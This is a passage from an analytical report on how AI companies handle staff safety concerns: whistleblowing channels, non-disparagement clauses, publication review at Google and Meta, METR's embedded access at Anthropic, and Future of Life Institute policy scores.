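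Staff can report concerns anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Staff probably never report many concerns this way, because they can raise them with colleagues in the company's chat channels.

Hotline reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, alternatively, to the president, Daniela Amodei, and both belong to the group that controls the company. Amodei is a co-founder, as is Jared Kaplan, who was the Responsible Scaling Officer when the policy came out. By November 2026 another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, held the post. The prospectus lists about 243 million shares for McCandlish, including some stock options, which would be worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. McCandlish also leads much of Anthropic's safety work, and so has the expertise to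 understand a technical complaint and the authority to fix the problem quickly. But a researcher who believes that the company has weakened its safety work would be complaining to the person who runs much of it.

Anthropic states that it considers an internal report of a breach legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law this statement rests on. It may rest partly on SB 53, since a breach of a published safety framework can also violate that law. If no law supports it, the statement may not help an employee in court.

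All the recipients AIWI describes are inside Anthropic, so an employee who wants to report to a regulator must rely on the law for protection. Reporting internally first may carry a risk. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75% of insiders in successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, and that people who did so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. The two figures describe different groups, so the gap between them does not measure how much reporting internally adds to the risk. The gap is still unsurprising, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

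Anthropic has promised to use continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews to check that it follows the policy. AIWI says no leading AI company had publicly made that commitment before. Anthropic had told METR informally how much staff used the channel, but had not published such figures by December 2025.

### Non-disparagement terms

The scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements led Anthropic to examine its own contracts. In July 2024 McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but that it had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that the company was removing the clauses, that former staff who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce one against anyone who raised safety concerns.

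That October the company included a similar promise in version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it still used would have to allow such concerns to be raised and could not be secret. The promise covers both the breadth and the secrecy of the terms OpenAI had used. Staff must still protect confidential information, however, and a safety finding is usually confidential until the company approves its release.

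### Two resignations and some public agreement

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and posted a farewell letter on X. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. In the letter, Sharma did not identify a decision that the pressure had changed or a study that anyone had blocked. Sharma's last project at Anthropic examined how AI assistants can distort people's beliefs and actions. Anthropic had published the results in January, though the subject was unflattering for a company that sells an AI assistant.

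Jacob Coxon's departure in September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote posts accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was warning about the industry in general and did not allege that Anthropic had suppressed a safety finding.

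Fortune also reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are among the current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Both do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They sided with a departing critic under their own names, weeks before the company filed to go public, which is good evidence that some researchers there do not fear punishment for voicing alarm.

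It is much weaker evidence about the rules, because the company's leaders were voicing alarm too. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly, so an employee who agreed with Coxon held a view close to his. Someone with evidence against a particular model, shortly before its launch, would be asking the company to give up much more. The posts also don't show how many colleagues agreed but kept quiet.

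The tolerance could also have causes other than a written policy. Well-known alignment researchers can easily find other jobs, and Anthropic would embarrass itself by dismissing one for saying that AI is dangerous, but a junior engineer has neither advantage. Tomek Korbak had also openly criticised his employer, OpenAI, apparently without reprisal, before it fired him in October.

### What staff may tell METR

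Amodei's essay also committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. On 15 October, two weeks after news of OpenAI's dismissals broke, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access.

METR's team has six members, with company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages this. An Anthropic researcher can therefore assume that talking to METR's team is part of the job, which is a large practical difference from Korbak's position at OpenAI.

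The three exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning the internal design of the models. The third could exclude some important safety findings, including ones about chain-of-thought monitoring, which depends on a model's design. An Anthropic researcher could presumably tell METR that this monitoring had become less reliable, but not describe the design change that caused it. That would make the warning hard for METR to check.

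Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. These terms followed difficult negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval.

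Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also relies on for its own research.

For an employee with a concern, the biggest uncertainty is confidentiality. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. Permission to speak freely to someone in the same office does not guarantee that a manager will never learn who said what. METR also has no authority over employment, so it could report that Anthropic had suppressed a finding but could not reinstate a researcher who lost their job.

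METR has not yet published an assessment under these terms, but two reports from November show how an earlier arrangement worked. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

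McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The safety argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company protecting its lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

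METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

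## Google DeepMind and Meta, where research sits inside large listed companies

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are ordinary for-profit corporations with publicly traded shares, and no foundation or trust has power over either board. Advertising brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in 2024 and nearly all of Meta's. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths at Meta. Outside investors therefore cannot force either company to suppress a safety finding, but they also cannot outvote the founders if the founders want to suppress one.

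Google bought DeepMind, the London start-up that now builds its Gemini models, in 2014 and for years let it run fairly independently. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for more autonomy and that Google rebuffed them in 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had considered a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. Google instead integrated DeepMind more closely, merging it in 2023 with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman. Axios described Google at the time as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

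### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known dispute over publication review in AI took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, and that the models absorbed racist and sexist language from training text too large for anyone to check. It also warned that fluent output could mislead readers into thinking a model understood what it wrote. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

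In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google authors. In an email to colleagues, which the newsletter Platformer published, she complained that the criticisms had come in a confidential document and that she was not supposed to know who had written them. She asked Google to explain who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if it did not, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and objected to her email to colleagues. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

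Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. A colleague had approved it before the reviewers could respond. The reviewers then decided that it did not meet Google's standard for publication because it left out relevant research. In Dean's account, the paper discussed the energy cost of large models without mentioning later gains in efficiency, and discussed bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

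These are ordinary scientific criticisms, and they may have been fair. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The proposed remedy is also hard to explain on scientific grounds, because removing the Google authors' names would have left every alleged omission in the paper and changed only its association with Google. The conference accepted the paper after its own peer review and published it in March 2021.

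That December, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they did not need to hide the real challenges.

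Another case shows how such a review could change a safety finding. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, worked on a paper showing that language models can reveal parts of the text they learned from, including private information. Reuters described internal messages in February 2021 in which Carlini complained that Google's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had removed a finding that a model had leaked copyrighted material. Google said that it did not object to the subject and that the draft had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could justify some of the edits, but "dangers" is not a legal term, and removing the copyright finding took out a research result rather than correcting its wording.

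Google completed an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure in February 2021 but did not publish its findings. Dean announced that the company would handle sensitive departures differently, tie part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals and streamline its approval of papers. Managers later promised researchers clearer rules on sensitive topics and a questionnaire for assessing a project's risks. These reforms might have made the review more predictable, but as reported, they gave authors no right to take a blocked paper to anyone outside Google's management.

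On the day of Dean's announcement, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. The company accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that Google has often presented high-profile dismissals as security or academic disputes. These descriptions can be accurate, but they also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company can cite a reason for the dismissal other than the concern the employee raised.

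Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group formed in 2018, called in an open letter for stronger legal whistleblower protections for AI researchers. The letter accused Google of tolerating only "research that supports its bottom line", Whistleblower Network News reported. That accusation is too broad, since Google continued to publish work on bias and privacy. Carlini's complaint supports a narrower charge, that Google's lawyers could soften unwelcome results before publication.

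### Tighter publication rules at DeepMind

Google's reasons for holding back research became more openly commercial after chatbots became a business. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Generative AI papers that managers considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One of the researchers could not imagine DeepMind now publishing anything like the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design modern language models are based on.

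Keeping a new training method secret protects a company's investment and may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Other claims in the newspaper's report concern safety more directly. One person said DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. A former researcher said the unit had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives affected companies time to fix flaws before it publishes. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

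The sources were anonymous and the blocked papers remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the papers were any good. If managers withheld a sound result because it made Gemini look bad, that was interference by any reasonable definition. The embargo is harder to classify because it applies to a broad class of papers and needs no improper motive in any single case, but it can also hold back a safety warning.

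### The lifetime ban on criticism in British contracts

Besides publication review, which covers research that employees want to release in the company's name, some of DeepMind's British staff signed a non-disparagement clause that restricts what they can say personally. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, accepted one in a confidentiality agreement in 2024. He says it forbids any criticism of Google forever and makes no exception for protected disclosures. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that many staff had to accept the clause as a condition of employment. OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, tied silence to equity that staff had already earned.

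In September 2026, Kirsch raised the clause with Google in a formal protected disclosure, and he says nothing changed. He resigned in early October over the company's military work, to which he objected partly on safety grounds. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes him as saying that current models are "not robust enough" for such uses, and that Google seems to have little ability to track how the military uses them.

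On 21 October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned for similar reasons, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch posted the text of his clause on X the same day. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

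On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson announced that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new employees so that the clause applies only while they work there. Existing contracts have not changed, and staff who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post want Google to remove the clause from them.

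Publicity may well have achieved in two weeks what a formal complaint had not achieved in a month or more. But Google did not say when it changed the terms for new employees. If it did so before 21 October, Kirsch's disclosure may have contributed.

The assurance of 30 October helps only people who have already left, and a later executive could withdraw it more easily than the company could rewrite a signed agreement. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the employees argue executives' assurances leave them unsure what they may say.

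### How section 43J can void a clause that still silences people

British law already limits such a clause. Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would stop the worker making a protected disclosure. It applies to separate confidentiality agreements as well as employment contracts, so it covers the kind of document Kirsch signed. The rest of the clause remains in force, so an employee has to work out whether making a particular statement to a particular person would count as a protected disclosure.

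Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds that a model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen, and managers decide to release the model anyway. The Act protects a report to the employer if it conveys information and the researcher reasonably believes that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the listed failures. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of them. The researcher doesn't have to prove that Google broke a law, and no contract term can forbid a report that meets these conditions.

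Outside the company, the conditions get stricter:

| Recipient | What the worker needs in addition |
|---|---|
| A body the government has prescribed for the subject, such as a regulator | A reasonable belief that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information and allegations are substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a journalist | A reasonable belief that the claims are substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a disclosure that is reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must also have already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed body, or reasonably expect punishment for doing so, or, where no prescribed body exists, reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence |
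| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but no need for an earlier report, a fear of punishment or a risk to evidence |

The protection in the last row could matter a great deal for catastrophic risks from AI, because it lets a researcher go straight to the public. But the researcher has to guess what an employment tribunal would later consider exceptionally serious and reasonable.

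The Act is also harder to rely on when a risk is uncertain, because it covers danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely". In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about breaches of legal duties, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster might fail that test. The researcher could reasonably reply that the test is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and that releasing the model would endanger people even if the disaster probably never came. Few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

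Much public criticism falls outside the Act. Liguori told the BBC that Google's military work made her feel ashamed to work there. That is an opinion and contains little information of the kind the Act describes, so section 43J may not release her from the clause. The same is probably true of a researcher's claim that Google is developing AI too fast, so a cautious employee would avoid making either statement.

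An employee who reads only the contract won't see these distinctions. Google could have added a sentence saying that the clause does not restrict protected disclosures, and it would have given up nothing because the law already requires that exception. One employee who spoke to the Washington Post doubted that Google could enforce the ban and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That is a guess about motive, since lawyers often copy old terms into new contracts without much thought, but the clause would frighten a cautious reader either way.

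The number of people the clause has silenced is unknown. Kirsch told Business Insider in April 2026, while he still worked at DeepMind, that he was "incredibly ashamed" of Google's new agreement with the Pentagon, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. More than 600 employees had just publicly asked the chief executive to reject that deal. Staff who discovered the clause only in October cannot have kept quiet because of it before then, though they may do so now. Fear of ordinary retaliation could account for much of the silence. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes Liguori describing that fear without reference to the contract: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak."

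Google says it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. An English employment tribunal may soon examine its treatment of an employee who dissented. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), by the campaign group Foxglove, describes an engineer who had helped organise a petition on Google's AI principles and distributed flyers about the war in Gaza. Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025. The engineer alleges unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and harm for whistleblowing. The case concerns how customers use Google's technology rather than a safety finding, but the tribunal may have to decide whether warnings about such use count as protected disclosures.

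Parliament has recently gone further on harassment and discrimination. A provision of the Employment Rights Act 2025 will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about either. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the provision takes effect in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements. A DeepMind researcher will then have a clearer right to speak about harassment by a manager than about a dangerous model.

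In May 2026, DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognise a union. Fortune called this an attempt to regain some of the leverage employees had in 2018, when protests led Google to abandon a Pentagon contract. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) lists the workers' demands, which included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google agreed to such terms in a contract, staff could enforce them, which they cannot do with an executive's assurance.

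### Meta's lawyers and research on children in virtual reality

The main allegations at Meta are that lawyers shaped research before it produced any results. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's virtual-reality headsets on 9 September 2025. They and other current and former employees had given Congress a large collection of internal documents with help from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid.

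This research on the safety of a consumer product covered bullying, sexual approaches to children and other harms that people inflict on each other in virtual spaces. It did not test AI models, so the case cannot show that Meta interferes with research on its AI. The case does provide an unusually detailed account, partly supported by documents, of how a technology company might control inconvenient research.

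The Washington Post, which examined the documents, reported that Meta's lawyers began to screen studies of sensitive subjects, and sometimes to edit or veto them, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal research in 2021 on the harm that Instagram might do to teenagers. The documents include advice to researchers on limiting the legal risk from their work. Researchers could involve lawyers in a study so that attorney–client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, might cover it. They could also write less directly and avoid calling anything "illegal" or "not compliant".

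In a disputed episode in Germany, Sattizahn and a colleague interviewed a mother who believed her sons did not meet strangers through their headset. Her teenage son told them that adults had made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn says a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of the teenager's account. Meta denies suppressing research and says the whistleblowers stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It also says privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

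Meta's explanation could be legally correct, but a company can delete a child's personal details and still record that researchers heard a credible report of abuse. The Post found that the internal report on the German research described parents' and teenagers' fears of such approaches but left out the boy's account.

Savage's testimony suggests that a US privacy law meant to protect children may have given Meta a reason not to collect data on how many children used its headsets. The law restricts what an online service can do with a child's data once it knows that the user is under 13. Savage told senators that if Meta acknowledged how many such children used its headsets, it would have to remove them, and would then have fewer active users to report to investors.

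AI developers could face a similar incentive. Many of their safety commitments take effect only after a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, so a developer can avoid the expensive obligation by skipping the test or choosing an easy one. A rule protecting completed research would not help a researcher who objects to this, and a whistleblower would have to persuade a regulator that a missing test mattered.

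A company could try to keep its most sensitive tests from an embedded evaluator by running them at its lawyers' request and claiming legal privilege. Anthropic's arrangement with METR excludes privileged information, as many such agreements would. But privilege has limits, and in October 2025 a District of Columbia judge rejected Meta's attempt to use it to withhold documents about its lawyers' advice on research into teenagers. The judge relied on an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said it had not deleted any findings.

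Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, published a critical memoir in 2025, and Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the order. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute records that US labour authorities found some of Meta's earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality terms illegal. This gives DeepMind employees some reason to want more than Google's assurance that it will not enforce its own clause.

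### Findings that threaten other parts of the business

Safety researchers are a small unit at each company, and their findings can hurt parts of the business they never studied. Carlini's paper was about language models, but copyright owners could cite it against any Google product built on them. Meta was facing lawsuits over Instagram's effects on teenagers while its researchers were planning studies of headsets, and an admission about headsets might have helped the people suing over Instagram. Google and Meta have the same strong commercial reasons as OpenAI and Anthropic to dislike bad news about their models, but they also have many other products to defend.

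Legal and communications staff can have good reasons to read a paper before it leaves the company, since it might expose personal data, reveal a trade secret or accuse someone of a crime without evidence. But their job is to protect the company, and they usually have no training in the research they are editing. Neither Google nor Meta has published a rule that limits them to these problems and leaves the conclusions to scientists. Without one, a researcher who objects to an edit has to argue with a department that answers to the same executives as the product teams.

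Size could also help. Alphabet earns enough from advertising to delay a Gemini model for months without running short of money, and Page and Brin could protect an unpopular research team from investors for as long as they liked. But nothing obliges them to, and a large company can dissolve such a team without dismissing anyone. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative-AI products, where it said they would continue to work on responsible AI. Neither a ban on retaliation nor a right to publish would have prevented this, because Meta had only reassigned its staff.

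## Written policies and ownership at the AI companies compared

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have written rules on raising concerns, though Google and Meta keep most of theirs private. The Future of Life Institute scores these policies out of 10 in its index of AI companies' safety practices. In November 2025 Google, an ordinary listed company, averaged 4.9, about the same as OpenAI (4.8) and Anthropic (4.7), whose ownership is meant to protect a public mission.

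All three scores rose in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July, and Anthropic moved narrowly ahead:

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | 0.5 |
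| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What raises a score

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) uses 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, quality control and AI-specific provisions. It scores each criterion from 0 to 10, averages the scores within each group and then averages the five groups. Most of the criteria come from the EU's whistleblowing directive, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems. ISO 37002 itself scored 8.35, far above any company.

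The evidence comes from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. If the institute has no information on a criterion, it gives a zero, so a company can raise its score just by answering. In July 2025 the institute published answers from only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Google and Anthropic answered in time for the November edition, and Google's average more than tripled. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was then the only one of the five American companies that hadn't responded. Meta answered in 2026, and its average more than doubled.

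Some of the improvement may be real, because Meta told the institute that it was developing a protocol for staff to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. The institute gave DeepSeek a zero because it found nothing to score, but DeepSeek may have internal rules that outsiders have never seen.

Companies' answers about their policies can be unreliable. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff needed management's approval to open an investigation, and that its policy explicitly prohibited dismissing or demoting people for reporting. In November it gave the opposite answer on both points, according to responses the institute published. xAI may have rewritten its policy within those four months, or someone may have filled in one of the forms carelessly. Outsiders can't check which, because the policy is private.

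Google's results give a rough idea of how much the scoring varies. In 2026 Google reported no changes to its policy and skipped the whistleblowing questions, yet its average score rose by 0.7. Its confidentiality score rose from 2 to 8 and its appeals score from 0 to 5, while its score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0. By comparison, the gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in third was only 0.3.

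The order of the top three also depends on some questionable scores. Google received a 9 for its AI-specific provisions, although it scored 10 on all four criteria in that group. With a 10, it would have averaged 5.8 and come first. OpenAI received a 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its hotline lets staff send follow-up questions to an anonymous caller. The scores can separate companies that disclose a fairly complete policy from those that disclose almost nothing, but they can't rank Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

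### Who is covered and who can read the rules

Companies with similar average scores can have different policies, as two criteria show. The first is who the policy protects. For full marks, it should cover at least current and former employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers, job applicants and people who help someone make a report. In November 2025, Anthropic and Google scored 10. OpenAI scored 3 because it had listed only current employees and contractors among those it protected from retaliation.

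OpenAI's score rose to 7 after it revised its policy in January 2026. Its new answer added research partners, suppliers and people who assist a whistleblower, but still left out former employees. This omission is significant because OpenAI's critics have often spoken after leaving. An employer can still sue former employees or give them a bad reference, and OpenAI once threatened to take away their vested equity.

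The other criterion is whether everyone covered can easily find the policy. In November the order on this criterion was almost the reverse, with OpenAI scoring 10, Google 2 and Anthropic, which had not yet published anything, 0. Anthropic's score rose to 10 once it published its policy. Google told the institute that it protects former employees and suppliers, but it keeps the policy on its internal systems, so they can't read the terms before deciding whether to speak.

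Publishing a policy can also lower its score. One criterion is whether the company protects people who go to the media after other channels have failed, or when the public faces imminent danger. In November 2025 all three companies scored 10 after telling the institute that they broadly protected disclosures to outsiders. Anthropic then published its policy, and its score fell to 0. OpenAI revised its own, and its score fell to 5. Google kept its policy private and its score stayed at 10. The scores most likely fell because the institute could check the published wording. If so, Google's 10 may be the least reliable of the three.

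Another of Google's answers has since come into doubt. In November 2025 Google said that its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses limited only public disclosure, and that reports to the company or to regulators were explicitly unrestricted. The institute gave it 9 out of 10 on this point in July 2026. But according to Andreas Kirsch, the lifetime clause in his DeepMind agreement contains no exception for protected disclosures. Google may have been describing its standard American contracts, or it may state the exception in another document, but a British employee reading that agreement would not have found the exception there.

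Only one of the 29 criteria deals directly with interference. It covers whether a policy protects people who report the suppression of safety test results, the deception of outside evaluators, or inadequate disclosure of risks. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 on it, while OpenAI scored 2. OpenAI had told the institute that its policy covered pressure to suppress safety concerns, but had not ticked the option for misleading communications to outsiders. None of the criteria covers whether researchers have a right to publish, or whether anyone can reverse a manager's decision to suppress a result.

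### Transparency ratings

*AI Companies*, by the campaign group AIWI, rates only how much of a company's reporting system outsiders can see, not the quality of its policy. At level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy and gives a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the policy, including who may report, how investigations work and what protection people get. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how much staff know about and trust it.

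When AIWI began its campaign in July 2025, only OpenAI had reached level 1. Anthropic followed that December, which left Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at level 0. As of the July 2026 edition of the institute's index, none of those four had published a full policy. AIWI placed no company at level 2, and the institute gave all nine companies it assessed a zero for measuring how well their systems work.

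Companies in other industries do publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. A count of cases reveals no trade secrets, so AI companies have little commercial reason to withhold one. They may fear that journalists would treat a large number as a sign of trouble.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute ranked the same policy third. AIWI could not assess private policies, and only Anthropic had published one to compare with OpenAI's. The institute counted private policies too, but relied largely on the companies' own accounts of them.

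### What AI staff know about their own policies

A good policy can fail because employees have never heard of it or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and says a large share did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One person found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences for using them, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which could deter people from finding out how to report.

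AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't support an estimate for the whole workforce. They are still useful for identifying specific obstacles, such as the link between training records and managers, which a company could easily remove.

In 2026 AIWI opened a more formal survey, developed with Coventry University and approved by the university's ethics board. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and the extended one ten. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI promises a report but has not announced any results.

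The survey has to protect its respondents while verifying that they work at these companies. To verify this, AIWI relies on where it recruits people, questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the form, which could reasonably confuse a nervous employee.

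Participation is voluntary, and respondents don't have to name their employer. The results might show which barriers respondents mention most often, but won't give a reporting rate for each company. AIWI says it doesn't intend to compare companies, partly so that respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse.

Alessia Vlasceanu, who led a University of Manchester study based on interviews with AI engineers, found that the engineers knew and cared about ethics but worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The study calls the result "compliance theatre". Interviews like these can explain why someone stays silent despite a policy, but they don't show how common such silence is at a particular company, or whether staff speak up more under a better policy.

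### Who controls each company

The companies differ much more in ownership than in policy. The table covers the four companies already discussed, plus xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, and Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models. The Future of Life Institute does not record who each head of safety reports to, so the fourth column lists the most senior safety post or body the institute identifies.

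| Company | Who chooses the board | Who can overrule the chief executive on safety | Senior safety post or body | Who can open an investigation without management's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Safety Advisory Group, which company leaders can override | The whistleblowing function, in which the board, compliance, legal and human resources have roles |
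| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority, and the founders control most votes on the rest | The board, whose majority the trust can replace | Responsible Scaling Officer, a post held by a co-founder | The whistleblowing function, by Anthropic's account |
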